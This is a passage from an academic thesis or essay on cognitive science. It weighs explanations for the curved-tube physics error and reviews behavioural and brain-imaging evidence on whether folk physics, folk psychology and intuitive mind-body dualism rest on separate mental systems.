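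The expectation might arise in perception or memory, before people start to reason. Freyd and Jones (1994), in *Representational Momentum for a Spiral Path*, tested this with animations of a ball travelling through a spiral tube. On leaving the tube, the ball followed a straight path, a path of constant curvature or a continuing spiral. Viewers then judged whether a test picture showed the ball where they had last seen it.

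As Dye describes the results, people's memories shifted forwards least for the straight path, more for the constant curve and most for the spiral. Since the shift is usually larger when something moves as people expect, Freyd and Jones concluded that people mentally represent the path as a spiral. Hubbard suggested in 1996 that such a curve could come from knowledge that is basically correct. An object moving in a circle has both momentum and a force pulling it inwards, and the mind might keep applying the inward force after the tube ends.

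People in these memory experiments don't have to predict or explain anything, so the results are good evidence that the error isn't just something people say to satisfy an experimenter. But a person who already believed in curved impetus might misremember the ball in the same way, so the belief could cause the shift rather than result from it.

Experiments with animation also conflict with the idea that seeing a ball go round makes the mind extend the curve. If that idea were right, animation should make the mistake more common. Kaiser and colleagues found that animation made it rarer, and McCloskey and Kohl found no difference.

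### A rule learned from handling objects

Peter White, a psychologist at Cardiff University, traces the error to people's experience of acting on things. According to his property-transmission hypothesis, people expect a cause to pass some of its properties to whatever it affects. He developed the hypothesis partly to explain why, in some animations, one moving shape seems to pull another it never touches.

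In 2012, White applied the idea to problems about motion. Someone who whirls a ball on a string can feel themselves making it go round. If people think the whirling gives the ball a circular motion that it keeps, they will expect it to go on circling after the string breaks. A curved tube could lead people to expect the same of a ball that comes out of it.

White presents this as an alternative to impetus theory, but the two are hard to tell apart because impetus could be the property that people think the tube passes on to the ball. White's explanation differs in that it starts from remembered actions and feelings of effort, and doesn't require a general belief about forces inside objects. As Dye points out, White did not run an experiment to test his explanation against the others.

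### Balls and running people

Dye proposes that people apply what is true of human bodies to balls. According to Jennings and Davies, Freyd and Jones had already suggested that people may expect the curve because they have watched living things move. Dye reports three preliminary studies, done with colleagues, that look at the idea directly.

In one experiment, people at Arizona State University ran as fast as they could out of a spiral drawn in chalk. The finish line was an arc eight feet from the exit, so the distance was the same in every direction. On average, the runners kept curving after they left the spiral, and so did children aged two to five in a smaller one. The researchers also asked students to predict the paths of a metal ball and a running person. The students expected both to curve by the same amount, whichever question came first. They may have been applying a rule to balls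 that is only correct for people.

This evidence is weak because the three studies come from a manuscript that was unfinished when Dye submitted the thesis in 2013, and Dye does not say how many people took part. The thesis also contains two experiments of its own, but they add little support.

In the first experiment, ten rats went through a spiral maze. Nine turned, on average, away from the direction of the spiral. Dye infers that the students' mistake reflects human movement in particular, not animal movement in general. But only 60 of the 100 runs were usable, and the maze had cracked and could not be turned over to test the other direction. Most of the rats also took over half a minute to leave, so the results can't show what a running rat would do.

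The second was an online survey of 271 physics teachers, who expected both balls and people to leave a spiral on a nearly straight path. Dye concludes that the teachers made the students' mistake in reverse, by treating people like balls. However, when Dye counted the two middle answers as straight, the average path for the person was straight, while the average path for the ball curved slightly in the opposite direction to the spiral, a small but reliable difference (p < 0.001).

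Even if the students' results hold up, they don't show that the students' idea about balls came from their idea about people. The influence could have run the other way, or the students could have extended the spiral in both drawings without thinking about either. The results from young children also fit Dye's proposal poorly. Small children curve when they run, yet Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt found that preschoolers predicted the ball's path better than schoolchildren did.

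Dye's idea still matters for Greene and Cohen's argument because, if it is right, their example of folk physics is a failure to distinguish agents from objects. That would count against two completely separate systems, though it wouldn't mean that people attribute minds to balls. A runner's path may curve because of how the body leans and steps, and a student could expect a ball to move the same way without thinking that it wants to.

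### Mental simulation

All these explanations try to account for a mistake. A newer line of research starts from people's successes, such as judging which way a stack of dishes will topple. In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people make such predictions by mental simulation, running an approximate model of the scene much as a video game does. For a tower of blocks, it would work like this:

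1. The person estimates where each block is. The estimates are slightly wrong, because vision is imprecise.
2. The mind builds a model of the tower from these estimates and moves it forward a moment at a time, using roughly correct rules for gravity, friction and collisions.
3. It does this several times, starting from slightly different positions to allow for the uncertainty.
4. The share of runs in which the tower falls becomes the person's judgement of how likely it is to fall.

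Correct physics can lead to a wrong answer when it is applied to an inexact estimate. Suppose a block 10 centimetres wide rests on another and sticks out by 4 centimetres. It would tip if more than half of it stuck out, so it is safe by 1 centimetre. Now suppose a person uses correct physics to imagine the block many times, but their estimates of the overhang vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. About 31% of the time, the estimated overhang will be more than 5 centimetres and the imagined block will fall, so the person will think a safe block looks risky.

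Noise of this kind can't explain the curved-tube error. Someone who misjudges the direction the ball comes out, but follows Newton's laws from there, will imagine it rolling in a slightly wrong *straight* line. Over many runs, the lines will scatter to both sides of the true path rather than all bend the same way.

Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, propose instead that people who draw the path are not simulating it. They tested this with a pendulum instead of a tube. Students in San Diego watched a computer display of a ball swinging on a cord. In the catching task, they moved a bucket to where the ball would land after a knife cut the cord. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's fall and showed only whether it had landed in the bucket. Afterwards the students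 drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

Smith and colleagues compared the responses of 32 students with those of a simulation model that used Newton's laws and allowed for uncertainty about distance and timing. The students' average responses were close to correct in both on-screen tasks. Where they were wrong, the model was usually wrong in the same direction, and the students' errors correlated with the model's at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing. A person who relied on a mistaken rule would be unlikely to make the same errors as a Newtonian model.

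The drawings were much worse. Only seven students drew roughly correct paths, and two of those got all four right. A student's drawings did not reliably predict where they put the bucket. None of the 32 students drew the path that impetus theory predicts, in which the ball continues along its arc for a while and then drops. Only 11% drew it in a 1981 study that used the same problem.

Smith and colleagues think people choose the method that suits the task. Getting a ball into a bucket requires a precise answer, which makes simulation worth the effort. For drawing a path, a rough verbal rule such as "it will go down and to the right" seems good enough. In a second experiment, 67 other students drew the path on a screen. Half of them first saw the pendulum swing, but this didn't improve their drawings. For a ball released at the top of its swing, which falls straight down, 6% of those who had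 seen the motion drew the path correctly, compared with 24% of those who had not.

Smith and colleagues also consider the possibility that a single system could explain everything, with drawing just giving a noisier reading of the same simulation. They think this is less likely because people make similar mistakes when they describe a path in words without drawing it first.

Their account fits the success of Jennings and Davies's catchers. It fits less well with an experiment that Vicovaro describes, in which people carried a ball while walking and tried to drop it on a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and so missed. They needed to be as precise as the students with the bucket, and they were handling a real ball. So something besides the need for precision must determine whether people use an accurate simulation.

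### Shortcuts in the simulation

The simulation theory also has a logical problem. If you imagine a collision ten times, and in four of those runs the ball hits the block and the block falls over, then the ball hits the block in at least four runs. If people judge probabilities by counting runs, they should never consistently think that two events together are more likely than one of them alone.

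In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments, with 60, 180 and 100 people, in which participants watched videos of physical scenes and judged how likely various outcomes were. Participants consistently rated a combination of two events as more likely than one of those events on its own, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

Ilona Bass and colleagues replied in 2021 that people may simulate only part of a scene. When asked about one event, someone may leave out an object that matters, while a question about two events may lead them to include it, which makes both seem more likely. Bass and colleagues can keep the idea of mental simulation only by giving up the idea that people simulate the whole scene.

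*Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning*, by Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Tomer Ullman (2025), presents a model that simulates a falling ball step by step, but is designed to take a shortcut when the path ahead seems clear, projecting a straight line instead. People who had to judge whether a ball would hit a target took longer when no straight path was available, even when the simulation would have taken the same time. They also made the mistakes that this shortcut would produce.

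These hybrid models explain how a person can have a good physical simulator and still make systematic mistakes. They don't yet explain the curved-tube error, because projecting a straight line from the mouth of the tube gives the right answer. To explain the error, they would need another shortcut that continues the tube's curve, and a reason people prefer that shortcut for balls but not for water.

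### From a systematic error to a separate system

Greene and Cohen are right that the wrong answers are not just random. People who get the tube problem wrong often expect the ball to keep curving as the tube did, so they must be adding something to what the diagram shows. It doesn't follow that they are adding a theory, or that the theory belongs to a system that handles only objects.

| Explanation | Source of the curve | Does it require a system just for objects? |
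|---|---|---|
| Impetus theory | A belief about forces inside moving objects | No, since a general reasoner could hold the belief |
| Answers made up on the spot | The look of the problem and similar remembered cases | No |
| Extending curves | Perception of motion, or memory for it | Only if the tendency is limited to inanimate things |
| Property transmission | Experience of acting on objects | No, since people could expect other kinds of cause to pass on their properties too |
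| Running bodies | Knowledge of how people move | No, and it suggests that knowledge of people affects judgements about objects |
| Simulation and verbal rules | A rule that people use instead of simulating | Perhaps for the simulator, but the error arises when people don't use it |

A general reasoning process could easily produce the curved-tube error. People who see 2, 4 and 6 will usually say that 8 comes next, and people asked to continue a spiral will usually draw more spiral. The same habit would lead them to expect the ball to keep curving. A relevant memory, such as water leaving a hose, could override the habit. Pattern continuation and memory together explain the difference between people's answers about the ball and the water better than impetus theory does, though researchers have not tested this combination directly. They could ask the same people to finish a decorative spiral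 and to draw the paths of the ball and of an ant walking out of the tube. If the answers were alike, there would be little reason to attribute the error to folk physics.

The conjunction fallacy shows more clearly that a systematic error need not come from a special system. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in 1983 with a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in judgements about moving objects. The two mistakes might have different causes, but it is at least as plausible that people apply one reasoning habit to both minds and matter.

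If people do hold an impetus theory, it fits Greene and Cohen's claim about ontology better than their claim about systems. In impetus theory, the ball gets its force from outside and uses it up, whereas Leslie's agents have a renewable force of their own. People who think this way do distinguish objects from agents, although they don't see objects as quite the passive lumps of matter that Newton described.

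People's correct predictions are better evidence for a specialised system than their errors. The San Diego students put the bucket in roughly the right place, but most of them could not draw the path that would take the ball there. Whatever they used to place the bucket seems to have been largely unavailable to them when they drew the path, and this kind of isolation is a mark of a Fodorian module. But they drew the path by some other means, so they had at least two ways of predicting how an object will move. Smith and colleagues mention a proposal for a further system that controls actions such as grabbing a real moving object. If these distinctions are right, "folk physics" covers several systems, and the curved-tube error probably comes from the least specialised of them.

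## Correlations between abilities and patterns of brain activity

If folk physics consists of several systems, a person who is good at one kind of physical prediction need not be good at another. Researchers can test this by giving the same people several physical tasks. If the people who are best at predicting how a tower will fall also tend to be best at judging which of two colliding balls is heavier, the two tasks probably share some ability. That ability could be very general, so researchers also measure other abilities and check whether the physical scores still correlate among people who score equally on them.

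### Whether physical skills go together

Mitko and Fischer (2020), in *When it all falls down*, showed 48 films of block towers about to fall to 100 people online. For each tower, people predicted which half of the platform most of the blocks would land on. They also took two spatial tests, which involved imagining folded paper and rotated shapes, and two tests of working memory, the ability to hold things in mind for a short time.

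Tower scores correlated at 0.31 with spatial ability and had almost no relation to working memory (−0.08). To check whether people also differed in something else, Mitko and Fischer split the towers into two sets and scored each person on both. The two scores correlated at 0.50, and still correlated at 0.46 after subtracting what the spatial and memory tests predicted. People therefore differed reliably in something that the other four tests did not measure.

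Adults with Williams syndrome did badly at a similar tower task, and their trouble may have been spatial. In Mitko and Fischer's sample, spatial ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in tower scores, so the task does not measure spatial ability alone. But people with Williams syndrome have much greater spatial difficulties than most of this sample, and those difficulties could still explain their poor performance.

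The unexplained skill might also be a skill with block towers and nothing else. Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023), in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, therefore gave 71 people five tasks that look quite different from one another:

- predicting which way a tower will fall
- tracking a bouncing disc while it is invisible
- judging which of two colliding bowling balls is heavier
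- judging which of two canisters is heavier from films of someone lifting them
- predicting whether a ball rolling down a ramp will knock an object off a platform

All ten correlations between pairs of tasks were positive, ranging from about 0.22 to 0.54 when converted to ordinary correlation coefficients. The researchers used half of the data to calculate a single score for what the tasks had in common. In the other half, this score explained between 21% and 47% of the variation in performance on each task. For every task except the bowling balls, it predicted performance about as well as people's earlier results on that task did.

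The common score was most closely related to the canister task, in which people judge a weight from how the lifter's body moves under the load. This is easy to understand if folk physics covers human bodies as well as inanimate things, as in Leslie's theory.

In the next experiment, 80 people took a shorter version of the five tasks, along with tests of mental rotation and working memory. People again differed reliably in physical skill after the researchers accounted for the other two tests. However, the researchers had excluded 122 people who did poorly on the memory test, on the assumption that they had not understood it or had not tried. If some of those people were trying, excluding them would have made working memory look less important than it is.

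Mitko and colleagues ran a stricter test by checking whether scores on the five tasks predict success at a new one. They showed 219 people photographs of household objects on a ramp and asked whether each object would stay put or move when released. Scores on this task correlated with scores on the short physics test at about 0.34, and at 0.25 after controlling for mental rotation and memory for faces. The lower figure corresponds to only about 6% of the variation, but the real relationship is probably stronger because both physical tests were short and noisy. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that some common ability helps people predict what solid objects will do.

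Neither paper tested social reasoning. The closest measure was memory for faces, which correlated with the ramp task at about 0.25, but remembering a face doesn't require any idea of what the person believes. Mitko and colleagues write that physical and social skills "appear to vary independently across individuals". They cite evidence from patients and brain scans, which can't show how the two skills are related among healthy people.

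To test whether folk psychology and folk physics are separate systems, researchers would have to give several physical tests and several social tests to the same large group. If the systems are separate, tests of the same kind should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of the other kind. It is far from certain that the social tests would show this pattern, since Gernsbacher and Yergeau found many cases in which theory-of-mind tests did not correlate. The best-known comparison of the two abilities, which found a negative correlation in boys with Asperger syndrome, used 15 participants and one test of each kind.

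### Regions that respond to objects and to minds

Brain imaging studies have compared physical and social thinking in the same people more often. Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. Almost every brain region is always somewhat active, so researchers compare a region's response in two conditions that ideally differ in only one respect.

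In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) scanned 12 people as they watched films of coloured block towers. The viewers judged either where the blocks would fall or whether there were more blue or yellow ones. The films were identical and the two questions were equally hard, yet 11 brain regions responded at least twice as strongly to the question about falling.

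Unlike the question about colour, that question also required viewers to make a prediction. So Fischer and colleagues showed the same people two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or interacted socially, much like Heider and Simmel's shapes. One dot became invisible for the last two seconds, and viewers had to imagine where it went. Five of the 11 regions, all in the frontal and parietal lobes, responded more to the bouncing dots. One other region responded more to the social dots.

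Even those five regions were active during the social films, especially towards the end. Fischer and colleagues suggest that viewers first worked out that one dot was chasing the other and then had to consider the walls and barriers to predict its path.

The researchers also gave the viewers easy and hard memory tasks, to find the regions that become more active when almost any task gets harder. On average, 44.7% of the physics regions responded to difficulty in both a spatial and a verbal memory task. The overall patterns for physics and memory were similar but reliably different. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the regions are partly specialised for physics and partly general, and compare them to a computer's graphics chip, which is designed to draw pictures but also suits other calculations. The regions also overlap with areas for planning actions and using tools, which fits the finding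 that some people with brain damage can no longer work out how to use an unfamiliar tool.

Two tasks that activate the same brain regions don't necessarily draw on the same ability. In Mitko and Fischer's study, tower scores were almost unrelated to working memory, although the two kinds of task activate much of the same tissue. Each point in a typical scan is about three millimetres across and contains an enormous number of neurons, so different neurons within it could be involved in each task.

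Other studies have looked at what information the physics regions carry. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, could tell from the pattern of activity how heavy an object was, even when its material and motion changed. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports recordings from part of the same network while people saw objects that were about to hit or miss something. The activity distinguished hits from misses 600 milliseconds before contact, with a peak accuracy of 94.2%. A decoder trained on rolling objects also worked on thrown ones before contact, and vice versa, as we would expect if the region represents the outcome rather than just a familiar-looking scene. The network probably doesn't work alone, since *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network*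 cites evidence that early visual areas also take part in physical prediction.

*Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* (Pramod, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) is the most revealing of these studies for the question of ontology. Thirteen people looked at photographs and watched for repeats, a task that didn't require them to think about physics. Some photographs showed objects that were stable or about to topple, others showed people in secure or precarious positions, and the rest showed people near animals, either safe or in danger from them.

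In the physics regions, the pattern for unstable objects resembled the pattern for people about to fall more than the pattern for people who were secure. This similarity did not extend to people in danger from an animal. The physics regions also responded more strongly overall to unstable scenes than to stable ones, both for objects (p = 0.02) and for people (p = 0.04), but danger from animals made no significant difference (p = 0.66). The sample was small because the pandemic cut the study short, and the first two p-values are not far below the usual threshold. Still, the regions seem to respond to a person about to fall much as they do to an object about to fall. This result in adults parallels the finding that babies expect a human hand to be solid.

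The best-known region for thinking about minds is the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain above each ear. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found that it responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, the same contrast researchers had used with autistic children. Carter and Huettel (2013) describe its activation as almost ubiquitous in studies of social thinking, although some researchers think its main function is to redirect attention. The photograph comparison is also imperfect because, as Perner and Leekam pointed out, an outdated photograph isn't false.

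### When one network quietens the other

The two sets of regions might be separate and still affect each other. Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, scanned 45 students as they worked on social and mechanical problems, half presented as short texts and half as films. In one mechanical text, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then brakes hard, and the student has to say whether the flare will land in front of the snowmobile. In one social text, a girl secretly takes some sweets and puts them back, and the student has to say whether her mother knows.

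Students spent 28% of the scanning time resting, which gave the researchers a baseline. In both texts and films, social problems raised activity above this baseline in one network and lowered it below baseline in another, while mechanical problems did the opposite.

People answered 68% of the mechanical problems correctly and 82% of the social ones, but this difference in difficulty can't explain the result. Rest is easier than either task, so if a region responded only to difficulty, its activity would change in the same direction from rest during both. Jack and colleagues also examined scans of 396 other people at rest. The areas whose activity most strongly rose and fell in opposition were almost the same as those found during the tasks (the maps correlated at 0.92 and 0.91).

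The result suggests that social and mechanical thinking differ but are not independent. If the two networks were independent, a story about a girl and her mother would not affect the mechanical network. Jack and colleagues infer that people have a limited ability to build social and mechanical representations at the same time. They suspect that the opposition between the networks helps people distinguish those who deserve moral concern from things they may freely manipulate, though their experiment did not test this.

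Jack and colleagues suggest that the same opposition might explain why some people are weak in one domain and strong in the other. This would need separate evidence, because the two networks could compete from moment to moment in everybody even if people with strong folk physics also had strong folk psychology. Similarly, good singers may well be good whistlers, even though nobody can sing and whistle a song at the same time.

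The suppression is also less general than the title suggests. The mechanical network was suppressed while students read or watched social problems, but not once the question appeared and they had to decide on an answer. In Fischer and colleagues' study, the social dots raised activity above baseline in all the regions that had responded to falling towers. This may be because a chase around obstacles involves a good deal of physics, whereas the question of what a girl's mother knows involves almost none.

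Fischer and colleagues also object that the mechanical tasks were explicit puzzles, more like the curved-tube diagram than everyday perception. The social tasks combined beliefs with emotion and moral conflict, and Jack and colleagues accept that they can't tell which of these caused the suppression.

### Surprising objects and surprising agents

Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned the brains of adults watching films based on infant experiments. In the physical films, an object might pass through another or vanish. In the psychological films, an agent might suddenly pursue a different goal or take a needlessly long route. Each surprising film had a similar-looking version in which events went as expected.

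The researchers drew predictions from an exploratory experiment with 17 people and registered them before testing them on 32 others. Because people's brains differ slightly in layout, they used Fischer and colleagues' moving dots to locate each person's physical and social regions. In the larger experiment, they located the general-purpose regions with a separate memory task. The smaller experiment had no such task, so they used part of the data on surprising films instead.

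| Regions | Stronger response to surprising objects? | Stronger response to surprising actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Left supramarginal gyrus (physical) | yes, in both experiments | no |
| Superior temporal sulcus (social) | not consistently | not consistently |
| Right frontal and anterior parietal regions (active in any hard task) | yes | yes |
| Early visual regions | no | no |

The left supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe, gave the clearest sign of a specialised process. For the larger experiment, Liu and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the difference between the region's responses to the two kinds of surprise. But the figures for this result are identical to those for the region's stronger overall response to physical films, and they don't match the separate effects for objects and agents. Recalculating from those effects gives a p-value of about 0.02, which still meets their threshold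 of 0.025.

The superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, responded more to agents than to objects, but it did not respond differently when an agent acted oddly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the odd actions were too easy to explain away, since a person who reaches for a different toy may just have changed their mind. That is plausible, but the study still found evidence of a specialised reaction only to impossible objects, not to irrational people.

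Early visual regions responded to new images, but no more to surprising events than to expected ones. This makes it less likely that surprising films hold attention only because of a simple visual feature, at least in adults.

Liu and colleagues then looked at 42 brain regions. They had selected 18 for responding differently to agents and objects, and 24 for vision or general mental effort. They scored each region on how much more it responded to one kind of film than the other. A region's score during expected events strongly predicted its score during surprising ones. Across the 18 specialised regions, the correlation was 0.79 in the smaller experiment and 0.80 in the larger one.

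That is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen those regions for their preferences. It is more informative that the other regions also had stable preferences, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.74, because the researchers had not chosen them for responding to agents or objects. The division between the two domains is therefore broad and extends to regions that neuroscientists usually consider general. Some of it could come from other differences between the films of agents and the films of objects, not all of which the researchers could measure.

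Among the specialised regions, those that responded more strongly to surprising objects responded, if anything, less strongly to surprising actions (correlations of −0.48 and −0.32, the second not significant). These correlations are across brain regions, so they don't mean that people who notice physical surprises miss psychological ones.

### An agent with a solid body

The larger experiment included four more films that involved both domains. In some, an agent went through a solid wall. In others, an agent moved as if to avoid an obstacle that the viewer could not see, and the film then showed that nothing was there.

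Each surprise requires both kinds of knowledge. An agent's straight path to its goal is surprising only when it takes the agent's solid body through a wall, and an empty space is surprising only when somebody has just gone out of their way to avoid it. To expect an obstacle there, a viewer has to assume that the agent wants to reach its goal without wasting effort and that solid bodies can't go through each other.

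Understanding even a simple action can require both folk psychology and folk physics. When Gergely's one-year-olds watched a circle jump over an obstacle, its goal explained why it moved in that direction and gave them a reason to expect an efficient route. But to judge that jumping was efficient, they had to treat both the circle and the obstacle as solid, and probably to have some idea that jumping takes more effort than moving along the ground.

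The surprising versions of these mixed films produced stronger responses in the supramarginal gyrus on both sides, the right superior temporal sulcus and the general-purpose regions. Liu and colleagues argue that people need to combine physical and psychological computations to understand such events, and warn that labelling the two domains as opposites may hide what they share.

This part of the evidence is tentative. The analysis was exploratory and used all four scanning runs, whereas the main results came from the first two. In those two runs, only the right superior temporal sulcus responded more to the surprising versions. Activity in both sets of regions also doesn't prove that they exchange information, since each could be reacting to a different aspect of the same film. But if physical and psychological thinking always suppressed each other, we would not expect both sets to respond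 more strongly to the same event.

### From regions to systems

These studies are strong evidence that the brain doesn't handle objects and minds in exactly the same way. The differences in brain activity appear with texts as well as films, and they remain when viewers do the same task and only the content of the films changes. But the studies don't show how many systems there are. Researchers identify "physics regions" and "social regions" by comparing physical with social thinking, and this comparison will usually produce two groups of regions, however many systems each group contains.

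Adult brain scans also cannot show where a division came from. Literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds especially strongly to written words. Writing is much too recent for humans to have evolved a reading system, so years of practice with print evidently produce this specialisation. Years of practice with people and objects might likewise produce a division between the two, so finding one in adults fits a single general learning system as well as it fits Greene and Cohen's evolutionary account. Scans of babies suggest that some of the organisation appears early, but researchers disagree about how closely an infant's brain resembles an adult's.

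Finally, a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Researchers could test whether a region is necessary by briefly disrupting it with magnetic pulses in healthy volunteers. If disrupting the left supramarginal gyrus made people worse at predicting how a tower will fall but not at predicting where Sally will look, and disrupting the temporoparietal junction did the reverse, the result would be a double dissociation in the same people on the same two tests.

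## Whether people think of minds as non-physical causes

When a woman pats her pockets and goes back upstairs, an onlooker may say that she wants her keys. The onlooker is explaining her movement by a desire, but hasn't said what a desire is. "She wants her keys" could describe a state of her brain, just as "saving your file" describes something a computer's circuits do. People can therefore use folk psychology without contradicting physics, unless they also think that minds are not physical or that nothing makes a mind do what it does.

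Someone could believe that minds are non-physical without believing that their choices are undetermined, or the reverse. A ghost might be non-physical and still have no choice about what it does. A radioactive atom is physical, but on the usual reading of quantum mechanics no earlier event determines when it decays. Greene and Cohen describe most people as both intuitive dualists, who take mind and brain to be separate things that affect each other, and intuitive libertarians. Libertarians in this sense believe in a free will that would be impossible under determinism, the view that the past and the laws of physics together allow only one future. Greene and Cohen think the two intuitions fit together naturally, since a mind outside physics could escape physical law.

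### How a clash could produce dualism

Paul Bloom traces dualism to a clash between folk physics and folk psychology. When a hand reaches for coffee, nobody sees the desire for coffee touch the hand, so people may conclude that desires are not physical.

In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, Iris Berent and Alexzander Sansiveri argue that if Bloom is right, watching someone act should engage both systems, the systems should interfere with each other, and people who find other minds harder to read should be less dualist. They cite the brain networks that suppress each other during social and mechanical problems as evidence of interference, although that suppression doesn't occur in every task.

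Bloom's reasoning has two weak points. If Leslie is right that infants credit agents with their own source of force, a hand that moves without a push breaks no rule, and there is no tension to resolve. Even if there is a tension, treating the desire as non-physical wouldn't resolve it. If solid things move only when something touches them, a desire with no surface is even less able to move a hand than a brain is. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised much the same objection with Descartes in 1643. People can settle on an answer that doesn't solve their problem, but it is less obvious that they would do so naturally.

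Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, describes a different version of Bloom's idea, in which infants have separate mechanisms for minds and objects, begin by thinking of minds without bodies, and learn to connect the two later. This version doesn't require the two mechanisms to clash, and if it is right, young children should be the strongest dualists. Saxe and colleagues' finding that babies expect a human hand to be solid doesn't settle whether infants think of minds without bodies, because it concerns the hand and not whatever moves it.

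### Copied bodies and life after death

Berent tests for dualism with two imaginary situations. In one, scientists make a replica of a person's body, and participants say which of the person's traits the replica will have. In the other, participants assume that people continue to exist in some form after death and say which traits will remain. Half of the 80 traits concern knowledge and belief, such as having the concept of a person, and the rest are actions and emotions, such as walking and anger, which people readily link to legs and faces.

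| | Will thoughts appear in the replica? | Will thoughts continue after death? |
|---|---|---|
| If the mind is separate from the body | perhaps not | quite possibly |
| If the mind is part of the body | yes | no |

The two tasks pull in opposite directions, so a habit of saying yes can't make someone look consistently dualist or consistently physicalist.

Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) describes how Berent and Rachel Theodore of the University of Connecticut gave such tasks to autistic people. Autistic participants were more likely than others to expect mental traits to appear in the replica and to think of these traits as inborn. Unlike the comparison group, they did not think that thoughts would outlast the body. Among non-autistic participants, those who had more trouble with theory-of-mind problems gave more physicalist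 answers.

This is what Bloom's account predicts if autism weakens theory of mind, and it is the best evidence that folk psychology is connected to dualism. But the account depends on a clash between two systems, and the experiment varied only one. A weakness in folk physics should also reduce dualism. Adults with Williams syndrome, who did badly at predicting which way towers would fall, should be less dualist than others despite their interest in people. That result would be much harder to explain without a clash.

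Several other things could have produced the autism result, including a more deliberate approach to the task. Berent told Nautilus that autistic people rely less on intuition and more on reasoning to understand what others think. Participants in a later version of the replica task read that the copy preserves every aspect of the body *and brain*. Anyone who knows that memories depend on the brain and reasons carefully from that sentence will answer that thoughts transfer to the copy.

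Religion is another possible explanation. *Does she still love and feel hungry?*, an experiment with 10,195 people in 24 countries, found that religion strengthens dualist tendencies. Autistic people are less likely to be religious. In one comparison that controlled for IQ, they were only 11% as likely as others to express strong belief in God. Someone who doesn't believe in souls should expect thoughts to appear in a perfect replica and to end at death, so a difference in religious belief could explain the results of both tasks. Weaker mind-reading might make a personal God harder to imagine. Theory of mind would then still matter, but through religion rather than through a clash with folk physics.

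### Men, women and autistic traits

In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, Berent (2023) looked for the same link without comparing autistic and non-autistic people. Women tend to do slightly better than men on theory-of-mind tests, so on Bloom's account they should be slightly more dualist. Berent recruited 240 people online and gave each of them both tasks.

Men were more likely than women to say that thoughts would appear in the replica, with odds about 2.7 times as high (p = 0.01). If a typical woman expected 40% of the thoughts to transfer, a typical man would expect about 64%. Men and women did not differ reliably on actions and emotions. In the afterlife task, men's odds of saying yes were about half of women's (p < 0.01), and the difference was similar for both kinds of trait.

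The afterlife result fits poorly with the idea that people see thoughts as especially detachable from the body. Participants as a whole did not reliably expect thoughts to outlast anger or walking (p > 0.11). Men may simply have been more sceptical that anything survives death, even though the instructions asked everyone to assume it.

A separate problem with the replica task is that people may imagine the replica as something like a clone, with the donor's legs and temper but without the language the donor learned. They would then deny it knowledge because knowledge comes from experience, not because they think knowledge is non-physical. In a separate sample of 242 people, Berent found that men were more willing than women to call mental traits innate. She treats this as a consequence of men's weaker dualism, but it could equally be why men expected more of the donor's mind to appear in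 the replica. It can't explain why men expected less of the mind to survive death.

Berent also gave participants short stories about people with true or false beliefs. Men were slightly less accurate (p = 0.04). Across the sample, accuracy correlated at 0.24 with a dualism score, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The score adds two differences:

dualism score = (thoughts − other traits, in the afterlife) + (other traits − thoughts, in the replica)

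A participant who clicks at random will average zero on this score, because the differences cancel out, and will also do badly on the stories. A few careless people could therefore produce a positive correlation even if theory of mind had no effect on dualism. Berent removed outliers, but that doesn't exclude people who were only somewhat careless.

In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, Berent, Boccagno and Hooley (2026) gave the tasks to 99 young adults, about half of whom had a history of self-injury. They excluded autistic people but measured autistic traits with a questionnaire. People with more of these traits gave more physicalist answers, particularly about thoughts (p = 0.045). The analysis was exploratory and the p-value is borderline, so the result adds only a little support.

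The result shared by everyone in that study is more informative. The odds of a trait persisting were about 2.6 times as high in the replica as in the afterlife. People evidently thought that copying a body preserves the mind better than destroying the body does, which is a sensible view for a physicalist. Berent and colleagues still describe the group as leaning towards dualism, because the difference between the replica and the afterlife was smaller for thoughts than for actions and emotions. So a "dualist" in this research may be someone who sees thinking as less bodily than walking, which is a much weaker belief than Greene and Cohen's argument requires.

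### Solid bodies and airy minds

Many people who deny having a soul might still think of minds as non-physical when they aren't reflecting. To test this, Berent and Sansiveri used a version of the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when the categories are paired in different ways.

In the first of five experiments, 32 students saw a pair of labels at the top of the screen, such as "body" and "object". A word appeared below, and they pressed one key if it belonged under either label and another key if it didn't. The words for bodies included "hand" and "leg", and those for minds included "ideas" and "thoughts". The label "object" covered things like chairs and balls, and the contrasting label, "stuff", covered water, sand, snow and mud. If people think of bodies as objects, they should sort faster when those two labels are paired.

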